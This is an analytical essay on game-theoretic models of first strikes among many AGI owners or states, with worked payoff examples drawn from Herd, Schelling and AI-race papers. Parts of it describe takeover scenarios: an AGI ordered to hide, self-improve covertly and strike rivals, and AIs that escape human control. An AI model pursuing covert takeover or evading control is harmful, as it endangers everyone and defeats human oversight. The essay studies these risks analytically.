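# First-strike games among many AI developers or states: why one-shot play may reward attack, and what changes as players are added

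## What is the claim that the first to attack wins?

A first-strike game models a standoff in which several parties can attack one another and the one that attacks first does better than its victims. Strategists built such models for nuclear war in the 1950s. Writers on artificial intelligence later asked whether advanced AI could produce a similar standoff with more parties, in which victims could not hit back.

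Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, posted a short version of this worry in August 2024, titled *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* It supposes that researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The systems obey, and the danger comes from the people who give them orders.

### Herd's argument

Herd expects the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can do roughly all human mental work) to follow their owners' instructions rather than act on the values of humanity at large. He thinks an instruction-following system is easier to build than one with good values of its own, and that its owners can correct it when something goes wrong. He also thinks the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone's combined, so even a weak technical case for instruction-following would give them an excuse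 to choose it.

The first owner could use such a system to stop anyone else from building another, which writers on AI safety call a pivotal act. In the original post, Herd doubts this will happen. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have no exotic way to disable the world's computer chips. It would have to break into rival projects, sabotage their software and then keep watch for new projects. That could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve to try. He thinks a government would be more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear escalation would also be higher.

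So AGIs spread and become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses each gain in capability to improve itself further. Eventually one owner orders his AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security does not reassure Herd, because the AGI need not touch anyone else's network while it prepares. It could set up self-copying factories underground, or away from Earth if necessary, and work there until it found an attack that would succeed. Herd's examples include drone and missile strikes on rival data centres and the people who control them, faked messages that set off nuclear launches, and diverted asteroids.

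Whoever attacks first probably wins, and Herd compares the result to a "non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with N players—and N increasing". "Non-iterated" means that the players meet only once, because the winner leaves no rival able to respond in a second round. A reader objected that real situations almost never have this form. Herd agreed that this had been true so far and that the label was not a perfect fit, but he thought AGI introduced something new, because the owners of a powerful AGI could be fairly sure of surviving and prospering if they defected first.

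Another reader pointed out that if a first attack can win, the first owner of an AGI could have used the same means to prevent the whole situation. Herd accepted that the capabilities are the same, but worried that scrupulous owners would put off a dangerous and bloody act, leaving the worst owner to go first. Two days after posting, he also changed his forecast, saying that the first groups to control an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving systems spread, even at some risk. If that is right, the game with many players may never start, because someone would strike while there are only one or two.

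Herd was somewhat less pessimistic about small numbers of players. He wrote that the world might survive a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless those systems found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with nine participants. The post gives no calculation to support the claim about small numbers. In a 2025 comment under the post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Herd wrote that the only strategies that could last were probably non-proliferation, which keeps new players out, or a benevolent takeover, which leaves only one.

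### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its players may be people, firms or states. Each player has a set of available actions and a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how much the player values it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to strike or hold without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each cell.

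| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A strikes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by striking and 3 by holding. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding. Striking is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is best for A whatever B does, and by symmetry it is B's as well. The dilemma is that both strike and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

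The outcome in which both strike is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual holding is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by striking. The exact numbers do not matter as long as each player ranks the outcomes in the order given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: defecting alone is best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone is worst. A player can make its choice from its own payoffs without knowing what the other wants, so reassurance about B's good intentions gives A no reason to hold.

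Repetition can change this, because a player who expects to meet the same opponent again can reward cooperation by cooperating next time and punish defection by defecting. In a one-shot game, players can't do this. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this type in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was interested in game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy.

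### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A side may strike first out of fear as well as greed. Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) studies a standoff in which both sides prefer peace to a successful attack but may still end up fighting. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), which illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be reasoning the same way.

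In Schelling's numerical version peace is worth 1 to each side, and a surprise attack on an unready opponent is worth h, which he sets at 0.5. The victim gets −h, and if both attack, both get 0. Here holding is best if the other side holds, and attacking is best if the other side attacks. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Now let there be a probability P that the other side attacks when it should not, through irrationality, accident or some preference that the payoffs have missed. A player who holds then expects

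(1 − P) × 1 − P × h,

and a player who attacks expects

(1 − P) × h + P × 0.

Holding is better as long as P is less than 1 − h, which is one half here. In Schelling's example, if each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking without reason, a joint policy of holding is worth 0.64 to each side, and a lone attack is worth 0.4 to the attacker. These values account for the chance that a side will itself attack without reason. If that chance is 0.8 for each side, joint holding is worth 0.04 and a lone attack 0.1, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

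Schelling had expected each side's fear to raise the other's gradually. In this model, two rational players instead take the risk into account and keep holding as long as both are below the limit. If even one crosses it, both attack for certain, because the other can foresee the attack and will try to strike first.

A footnote in the same chapter applies more directly to Herd's scenario. If winning is worth more than peace (h > 1) and a surprise attack always succeeds, attacking is dominant for both sides, so each would attack even if it did not fear the other. Schelling then supposes that surprise succeeds only with probability Q. This lowers the expected value of a lone attack to Q × h, and if that is below 1, holding can again be the best joint choice. Herd's owner, who gains the whole future and expects to survive the attack, looks like a player with a very large h, so whether attacking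 is dominant for him depends on how reliable the attack is.

This is why nuclear strategists cared so much about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Schelling compared two kinds of balance between gunmen. In the Old West, either could kill the other, so it was urgent to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first. The first-strike advantage, meaning how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first, can therefore be large even between equals. It becomes small only when each side could still destroy the other after being hit first.

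### Where a decisive advantage might come from

The early literature on AI and war was mostly about a leader and laggards, not equals. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) discussed how advanced AI differs from the historical experience with nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison around the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of technology as AIs design their successors. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. With AI, even a lead of a few months could put rivals many technological generations behind if research ran many times faster during those months. That gap might let the leader safely disarm even nuclear-armed states. Shulman and Armstrong thought it much less likely that any one generation of technology would give a decisive edge over the one just before it.

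Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" the usual name for such a lead. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough strategic superiority for complete world domination. The advantage is relative to what others have, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might give little advantage now.

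In Herd's scenario, the attacker starts roughly level with the others, secretly builds up an advantage of this kind, and only then strikes. "The first to attack wins" is therefore shorthand for two claims, that whoever starts the build-up first can stay ahead and that nobody notices in time to interfere. It does not follow merely from two AGIs having the same abilities today.

Eli Tyre tries to state the conditions for this sort of conflict in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a post that Herd cites. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive act is needed if the decisive form of warfare favours offence over defence, or slightly greater intelligence over much greater material resources. In either case, the weapon must also be cheap to develop or possible to develop without being noticed. Nuclear weapons strongly favour offence, but building them takes scarce uranium and difficult, expensive work,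 so the international community has been able to hold the number of nuclear powers to about nine.

Tyre thinks conflict between AIs would probably meet the conditions, because an attacker can pick the most favourable line of attack while a defender must cover every one, and each new generation of technology opens more. A reader answered that Russia also had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to overrun it. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, and suggested that total war, in which the aggressor wants to annihilate the enemy rather than take what it has, is rare in history but might be more common between AIs.

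Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also thought that well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop hostile ones, both because attack is easier and because people might not trust the well-behaved systems with the powers they needed. Byrnes was writing about AIs that have escaped human control, and Tyre's attacker is also a hostile superintelligence. Herd's attacker is a person who gives orders and has a reason to limit the damage, because he wants somewhere to live afterwards. Herd fears, though, that the most ruthless owners would accept a great deal of damage.

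### Racing and attacking

Hurrying to build an AI system is different from using one against rivals, though discussions of AI competition often conflate the two. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on safety to finish sooner. The harm in that model is accidental and can occur even if no team is hostile. In Herd's scenario, the systems work as their owners wish, and the harm is deliberate. Even a developer that had been careful about safety could therefore attack its rivals.

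Racing and attacking can each give a reason for the other. Shulman and Armstrong expected states to push AI research harder the less they trusted a rival with overwhelming power, so that fear of a later attack drives the race. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states or companies might launch pre-emptive strikes merely because they perceive a rival to be making progress, before anyone has built an AGI. Such a strike would use existing weapons, and a victim with nuclear weapons could retaliate with them. The strike game, by contrast, begins when N players can each already disable the others with AI, and each must choose whether to strike or hold. A finding that more competitors make a race less safe therefore does not by itself show that more armed players make a strike more likely.

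### Three assumptions

That game has the bleak result Herd describes only if a strike is decisive. The strike must disable every rival that could retaliate, and the winner must then be able to keep new rivals from arising. Schelling's Q shows why this matters, since even a very large prize gives little reason to attack if the attempt is unreliable enough.

The claim also assumes that the players face the choice only once. Shulman and Armstrong give a reason this might be so. A state that secretly broke an AI treaty could become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions, whereas other states can punish violations of nuclear agreements afterward. But developers and states deal with each other for years before anyone could strike, and a player that holds off today can make the same choice again tomorrow.

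Finally, the argument requires that more players make matters worse. Herd takes this for granted when he writes "N increasing", and his remark that a small N might be survivable depends on it. Schelling discussed larger games only briefly, noting that two sides have less reason to relax their alert systems together if either must also expect attack from elsewhere. That gives Herd some support. But each additional owner of an AGI is also another rival that a first strike has to disable, which counts against his assumption.

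## Is this game a prisoner's dilemma?

Herd's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma holds only if an owner of AGI would rather win a war than live in peace and a general attack would leave all the owners worse off than peace. Neither condition is obviously true, and a small model shows when both are.

### The strike game

Suppose N players can each disable all the others. Each chooses to strike or hold without seeing what the rest choose. If all hold, each gets v, the value of continued peace. If anyone strikes, one striker, chosen at random, wins. The winner gets W, the value of victory minus the damage the strike does to the winner, and everyone else gets 0. The random draw stands for small differences in timing and luck that nobody can foresee.

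If no one else strikes, a player gets W by striking and v by holding. If k others strike, a player who joins them has one chance in k + 1 of winning, so striking is worth W/(k + 1) on average and holding is worth 0. A player who is sure that someone else will strike should therefore strike too, whatever W and v are. The table gives one player's payoffs when v is 10.

| Others who strike | Hold | Strike, W = 15 | Strike, W = 8 |
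|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

With two players, only the top two rows can occur. With ten, the number of other strikers can be anything from 0 to 9.

When W is 15, striking beats holding in every row, so it is dominant. If everyone strikes, each player expects 7.5 with two players and 1.5 with ten, although each would get 10 if everyone held. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever W > v > W/N.

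Whether the strike game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma depends on the definition. It meets the two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central: defecting is dominant, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. It fails a stricter definition, which the encyclopedia attributes to Schelling and Per Molander, under which each additional cooperator must make everybody better off. In the strike game, a player who holds gets 0 whether one rival strikes or nine do. The encyclopedia also takes from Philip Pettit a distinction between free riders, who enjoy what others provide, and "foul dealers", who gain by hurting others. Its example of foul dealing is very close to the strike game. Several equally qualified people apply for one job, and if only one of them lies, the liar is sure to get it. If they all lie, their chances are equal again,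 but each also risks exposure.

When W is 8, the top row of the table changes. A player who expects everyone else to hold gets 10 by holding and 8 by striking, so universal peace is an equilibrium. Universal attack is also an equilibrium, because a player who holds while others strike gets nothing. No mixture of strikers and holders is stable, since each holder could gain a chance of winning by striking too. This is an assurance game, which arises whenever v > W. Because that condition does not depend on N, adding players cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma unless it also changes the value of peace or victory.

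There is no dilemma if peace is worth less to each player (v) than a general attack (W/N). With two players and W = 25, a general attack gives each an expected 12.5, while peace gives each 10. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the name for a race in which unsafe development is dominant and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones in each round. That race becomes a social dilemma only when the private risk that players accumulate can exceed about 13%. Adding players has a similar effect in the strike game. With ten players and W = 25, a general attack is worth only 2.5 to each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

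Which case applies depends partly on what the players want. Suppose a winner would take all the resources, while peace would give each player an equal share. A player who values resources in proportion to their amount will then prefer winning to peace unless the war destroys most of the resources. A player who mainly wants safety, comfort and a long life could get nearly all of that from an equal share, and might not accept even modest damage to gain the rest. Herd expects the people in charge of AGI projects to like power, which suggests W > v, but that is a guess about their characters.

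### When striking has its own cost

In the base model, a striker who loses the draw does no worse than a player who held. This assumption favors striking, since an attack might use up resources or give the winner more reason to punish the losing striker. Suppose instead that striking reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount f, whether or not the player wins.

With ten players, v = 10, W = 15 and f = 2, a lone striker gets 13, which is better than peace. A player that joins six other strikers gets 15/7 − 2, or about 0.14, just above the 0 it would get by holding. If it joins seven others, it gets about −0.13. A player should therefore strike if it expects six or fewer others to strike, and otherwise hold.

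This is closer to chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Peace is still not stable. In the stable outcomes where no player randomises, exactly seven players strike and three hold, so the cost reduces the number of attackers but doesn't prevent the attack.

The same cost leaves the two-player game a prisoner's dilemma, because striking against a striker is still worth 5.5. The chicken pattern occurs only if f is between W/N and W − v, which is between 1.5 and 5 for ten players. With two players, no value of f works, because it would have to be above 7.5 and below 5. If f is above 5, a lone strike is worth less than peace, and everyone holding becomes an equilibrium for any number of players.

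### Greed, fear and risk dominance

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would attack out of greed even if it expected peace, so reassurance is useless. In the assurance game, a player's only reason to attack is fear that someone else will, so evidence that rivals don't intend to attack can keep the peace.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hunters have little difficulty if they move in turn, because the second sees the first go after the stag and does the same. Moving in turn does not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because the second player does best by defecting even after seeing the first cooperate. Visible restraint would reassure rivals less in the strike game than in the stag hunt, because a player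 who holds back can still strike later.

With two players, v = 10 and W = 8, the better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival strikes. Holding is worth (1 − p) × 10, and striking is worth (1 − p) × 8 + p × 4. Holding is better only if p is below one third, so a player can do better by attacking even when it thinks the rival will probably hold.

Game theorists compare two equilibria of this kind by asking which action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either one. The equilibrium in which both players take that best action is called risk-dominant. At even odds, holding is worth 5 on average and striking 6, so general attack is risk-dominant here even though both players prefer peace. In the two-player strike game, general attack is risk-dominant whenever W is more than two thirds of v. If W falls to 6, striking is worth 4.5 and peace becomes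 risk-dominant.

Assuming even odds is a convention for a player who knows nothing about the other, and developers and states usually know something. Risk dominance is therefore better read as a measure of how much doubt peace can survive than as a forecast. With more players, peace survives less doubt about each one, because all of them have to refrain from striking. A player who follows a more cautious rule, choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, would strike in every assurance game. But the encyclopedia notes that this rule makes most sense against an opponent who wants you to do badly, and in an assurance game a rational rival may be happy to see you do well.

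### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who write about AI competition also disagree about whether to call it a prisoner's dilemma, though the choice they study is usually whether to build or deploy a system, not whether to attack with one. The harm in their models comes mostly from losing control of the AI. The structure is similar enough that their disagreement is relevant to the strike game.

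At a meeting that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, held in October 2026, one view was that everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but that each company or country does better by starting it (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Some participants denied that this made the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control over superintelligence would be very unstable, because either side could break out of an agreement and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash made a related argument in 2026. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people worried about AI safety think that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%.

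A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes both and disagrees. In its model, each side gets 0 if neither builds. A side that builds alone either keeps control of its AI and wins at the other's expense, or loses control and dooms both. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first. Building alone beats mutual restraint only when the risk of doom is below 1/(1 + r), where doom is r times as bad as winning is good. Above that limit, the game is a stag hunt. The limit is 50%, roughly Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

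How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this limit, because nobody loses a race when both sides refrain or when you are the only one building. The post concludes that, above the limit, a treaty would need verification and assurance more than enforcement. A reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, particularly for a leader who hoped that superintelligence would let him live indefinitely. That would raise the limit back towards Ash's number.

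Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a model of two countries at RAND. Each country chooses baseline development or a faster kind that neglects risk. Exactly one will develop AGI first and get A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, for instance because the AI is uncontrolled or the rivalry leads to war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

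(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a coordination game with the structure of an assurance game if c is larger than the left-hand side.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The left-hand side is 2. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country. If c is 1, accelerating alone is worth 7 and mutual acceleration 5, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, accelerating alone is worth 5, so a country that expects restraint prefers restraint. The cost only has to exceed the 2 that a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not, rather than the whole gap of 8 between first and second place.

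But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is, because it will bear c either way and accelerating still improves its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) starts from this last point and reaches a much bleaker result. Two players can each deploy AGI. The leader pays a development cost and takes the prize if the AI is aligned. If the AI is misaligned, both players suffer a catastrophe. Tan compares the payoffs from leading and following. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out.

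Suppose the prize is 60, the chance of alignment is one half, development costs 10, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The follower gets no prize and expects −50. Leading is better by 20, although its expected value is negative. If the loss is 200 instead, the leader expects −80 and the follower −100, so leading is still better by 20.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 20 to 120 with a catastrophe of 100, and from 20 to 220 with a catastrophe of 200. A larger catastrophe doesn't change the decision to deploy, but it means players deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff in which the other side can retaliate. There, a player who waits survives, so the expected loss from war reduces only the payoff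 from striking.

The cancellation depends on both players' AIs being equally likely to be aligned. If each player believes that its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a worse catastrophe gives each more reason to deploy. For a player who thinks its own AI has a 0.5 chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 0.4 chance, the added benefit of leading equals a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival's AI was safer would have a reason to wait.

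Tan's algebra does not really conflict with that of Abraham and colleagues at RAND, but his comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, a player who expects its rival to wait does better by waiting (0) than by deploying (−30), while a player who expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying (−30) than by waiting (−50). The suicide region is therefore an assurance game in which Tan takes the bad equilibrium as given. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe a time before the race, when countries can still choose to cooperate, whereas his model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. He also accepts that a leader with reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time would go back to weighing the risks. The remaining disagreement is over whether a player can expect its rival to wait, which neither model settles.

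### Can one player's restraint reduce the danger?

In both of those models, holding back does nothing to prevent a catastrophe once the rival has gone ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence, drops that assumption. Its two states choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses prioritizes safety and can still come first, but is less likely to. The winner's level of safety then determines the risk for everyone. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and a winner that paused has none.

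In one example, two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 18%, and the risk falls to about 12%. By the paper's formulas, a state whose rival pauses should also pause if the loss from catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state whose rival races should pause only if the loss is more than about 8.9 times that value.

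Below the lower limit, a race is the only equilibrium. Between the limits the states are in an assurance game, and above the upper limit pausing is the dominant strategy. With somewhat more technological uncertainty the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory. When one state is ahead, its best choice may be to pause while the laggard still races. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as states come to see the risk as larger.

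Their result holds only if the cautious state can still win and the winner can stop the loser from building something dangerous later. It also shows that Tan's conclusion requires both a shared catastrophe and a rival whose deployment brings the full risk by itself, so that a player's own restraint does not reduce the risk if the rival deploys.

The strike game can also include a shared loss. Suppose a striker's prize is 15 before any damage, and any attack reduces every player's payoff by d, whoever starts it and however many join. With v = 10 and two players, a lone striker gets 15 − d, so peace is an equilibrium once d is above 5. Attack remains an equilibrium too, because striking against a striker yields 7.5 more than holding, whatever the value of d. Both choices include the same loss, so d cancels, as it does in Tan's model.

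But a player is rarely certain that its rival will strike. If d is 7, holding is better as long as the probability of a rival strike is below about 0.21. If d is 20, the limit rises to about 0.67, and it approaches 1 as d grows. A larger shared catastrophe therefore deters a player who has any real doubt that the rival will strike. Tan's cancellation is complete only if the player is certain of a rival strike.

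## Why would more players make a first strike more likely?

Each player in a ten-player game has nine rivals that could strike first, compared with one in a two-player game. Adding players therefore means that more of them could strike for their own reasons. It also gives players who would prefer not to attack a stronger reason to do so out of fear.

### One striker is enough

Suppose each player strikes with probability p, for whatever reason, and the players' choices are independent. All N players hold with probability (1 − p)^N, so someone strikes with probability

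1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each player independently has a 1% chance of launching a first strike, the chance that at least one does is about 2% with two players, 9.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, even though no player has become more aggressive.

If everyone faces the choice again each year, the risk of an attack grows over time, just as it does when players are added. This fits Herd's doubt, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, that even a small group could survive indefinitely. If each owner had a 1% chance of striking in any given year, the chance of an attack within ten years would be 26% with three owners and 60% with nine. With three owners, it would reach 78% over fifty years. The 1% is invented, but any constant risk eventually makes an attack very likely.

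Players also differ in how likely they are to strike. If nine players each have a 0.1% chance of striking, the chance of an attack is 0.9%. Adding a tenth player with a 10% chance raises it to 10.8%. The risk can therefore depend much more on who joins than on how many join, which fits Herd's fear that the worst owner will act first.

A striker need not be malicious or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly thinks it is good. The most optimistic member decides what happens, however sensible the average estimate is. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a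 normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake, but the chance that at least one of four people makes it is about 50%.

One of their historical cases is the secret of how the hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In the strike game, an AGI owner who sincerely believed that his victory would save the world from a worse ruler could similarly judge that he should strike.

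Bostrom and colleagues extend the unilateralist's curse to cases where one member can spoil something that requires everyone's cooperation. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Peace in the strike game also requires every player to refrain from attacking.

The 63% figure for a hundred players depends heavily on the players choosing independently. If all players always made the same choice, the chance of an attack would stay at 1% for any N. In an intermediate case, nobody strikes in calm times, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis in which each player independently strikes with probability 10%. Each player's overall chance of striking is still 1%, but with a hundred players the chance of an attack is about 10%, because someone will almost certainly strike in a crisis.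 One reader of Herd's post expected all the main participants to have superhuman advice. If that advice came from similar systems, the players' choices might be strongly correlated, although an error in the advice could also affect all of them at once.

The probability p might itself depend on N, because agents can be more cautious when more of them are able to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rational bidder at an auction bids less than his own estimate of the item's value, because winning suggests he has overestimated it. Someone who could act alone can make a similar correction. In their model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0. Each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum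 post, likewise disputes the idea that the curse afflicts agents however they reason.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. That doubt is reasonable for publishing secrets or releasing inventions, but it is weaker here because a strike in the base model leaves every other player with nothing.

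So as the group grows, a well-meaning player who understands the curse should become more reluctant to act, while one who mainly fears being attacked has a reason to become less reluctant.

### How much trust peace requires

Consider the assurance game, in which peace is worth more than victory (v > W). Let each rival hold with probability q, independently of the others. A player who holds gets v only if all N − 1 rivals also hold, so holding is worth

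v q^(N−1).

To work out the value of striking, suppose for a moment that this player also strikes with probability 1 − q. Someone then strikes with probability 1 − q^N. All N players are equally likely to be the winner, so this player wins with probability (1 − q^N)/N. It can win only by striking, which it does with probability 1 − q. Dividing by 1 − q gives its chance of winning once it has decided to strike. Striking is therefore worth

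W(1 − q^N) / (N(1 − q)).

With v = 10 and W = 8, holding is again best in the two-player game if q is above two thirds. The table shows this threshold for larger games and the chance that all the rivals hold when q equals it.

| N | q above which holding is best | Chance that all rivals hold at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
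| 100 | 0.996 | 0.65 |

The last column hardly changes as players are added. For these payoffs, a player should hold if it is about two-thirds sure that nobody else will strike, whether it has one rival or ninety-nine. But it is much harder to be that sure of ninety-nine rivals together than of one. With two players, a player can hold even if it thinks its rival has a 30% chance of striking. With ten, it can hold only if it thinks the chance is below 5% for each rival.

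Making victory less attractive does less to discourage a first strike when there are more players. If W is only 4, holding is best in the two-player game as long as q is above 0.25, but with ten players q must be above 0.84. If each rival is equally likely to hold or strike, holding is best with two players when W is below two thirds of v, but with ten players W must be below about one hundredth of v.

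None of this applies when W is greater than v, because adding rivals cannot make striking any more dominant than it already is.

### How fear spreads

Suppose there are ten players, and each has a 4% chance of being reckless, which means it will strike whatever the others do. The rest value victory at 8 and peace at 10, and they hold back as long as each rival's chance of striking is no more than about 4.6%. Since that chance is 4%, none of them strikes. The chance of an attack is still about a third, because any of the ten could be reckless.

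Now suppose each player also has a 10% chance of valuing victory at 9.5. Such a player still prefers peace, but with nine rivals it can tolerate only about a 1.1% chance that each will strike. The 4% chance that each rival is reckless exceeds that limit, so it strikes. Players who value victory at 8 therefore expect each rival to strike with probability 14%, and they strike too. Everyone attacks, even though each player had a 96% chance of preferring peace.

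With two players, the same mixture can remain peaceful. A player who values victory at 9.5 can tolerate up to a 9.5% chance that its one rival will strike, so a 4% chance that the rival is reckless isn't enough to make it strike first. If only reckless players strike, the chance of an attack is about 8%.

Schelling's model of surprise attack contains a similar step for two sides. Adding players lowers the risk that each can tolerate and increases the number who might cross that limit. To have a reason to strike first, a player only has to think that some rival may be afraid, or may think that others are, even if it believes no rival wants a war.

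Uncertainty about technology could start this process. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post that argues for a shared international AI programme, people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. Rival states therefore have a reason to act early. In the strike game, a player may not know how many rivals can already strike or how likely each is to do so.

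### Older work on group size

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices in which each of many people either does something or doesn't, and everyone's payoff depends on how many do it. The helmets in the title refer to ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the others did. One player said nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

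Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who, by restraining themselves, end up better off than if nobody did, even if everyone else carries on as before. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to cover its cost, however many other ships use the light for free. Whalers who agree to limit their catch have a harder problem, because enough unrestrained whalers can undo the benefit however many others hold back. In the strike game, a single outsider can undo the benefit, so k equals N, the total number of players, and each new owner of an AGI must also join for the agreement to be worth anything.

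This gives some support to Herd, who is more hopeful about small numbers. He suggests that a few owners with similar values might jointly prevent anyone else from building an AGI. But Schelling also found games in which adding people helps. If a fixed number of cooperators is enough to make cooperation the best choice for everyone else, a small group may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma while a larger one can sustain cooperation. In the strike game, however, the required number grows with the group.

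Schelling thought communication might be enough for players to reach the good equilibrium in a game that also has a bad one, since nobody would have a reason to leave it once everyone expected it. He suggested that carrying a visible weapon might be such a game, and asked whether nuclear weapons were similar. If the weapons are hidden, people cannot tell how many others are armed, so they do not know which choice is best for them. Hidden preparations for a first strike would cause the same problem.

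Also in 1973, Henry Hamburger proved that some N-person prisoner's dilemmas are equivalent to a set of two-player ones, as Dawes (1974) explains in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*. When the payoffs to cooperating and defecting both change by constant amounts with each additional cooperator, each player does as well as if it were playing a separate prisoner's dilemma against every other player. With ten players and one defector, a cooperator would still get the full reward in eight of its nine games. In the strike game, by contrast, it would get nothing, so it would be a mistake to treat ten AGI owners as 45 separate two-sided standoffs.

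Dawes also gives a model of a commons, a resource that everyone shares, in which the temptation to defect grows with the group. A defector gains d, and the whole group pays a fine of d + λ, divided equally. The defector's net gain is

d − (d + λ)/N.

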